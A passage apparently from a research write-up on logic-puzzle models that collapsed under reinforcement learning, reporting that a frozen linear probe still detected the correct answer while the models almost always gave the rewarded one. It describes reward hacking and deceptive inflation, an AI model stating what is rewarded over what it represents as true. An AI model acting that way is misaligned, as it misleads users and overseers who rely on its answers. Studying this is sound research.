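In the collapsed logic-puzzle models, Bottman and Oblomkov also looked for signs that the model still represented the right answer. They trained a linear probe on the activations before reinforcement learning and left it unchanged. After the collapse, the models almost always answered that a conclusion followed from the premises, but the probe still separated conclusions that followed from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 92–99%. Deceptive inflation doesn't require a policy to represent the truth that it obscures, but these models apparently did represent it and had learned to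 give the answer that was rewarded.
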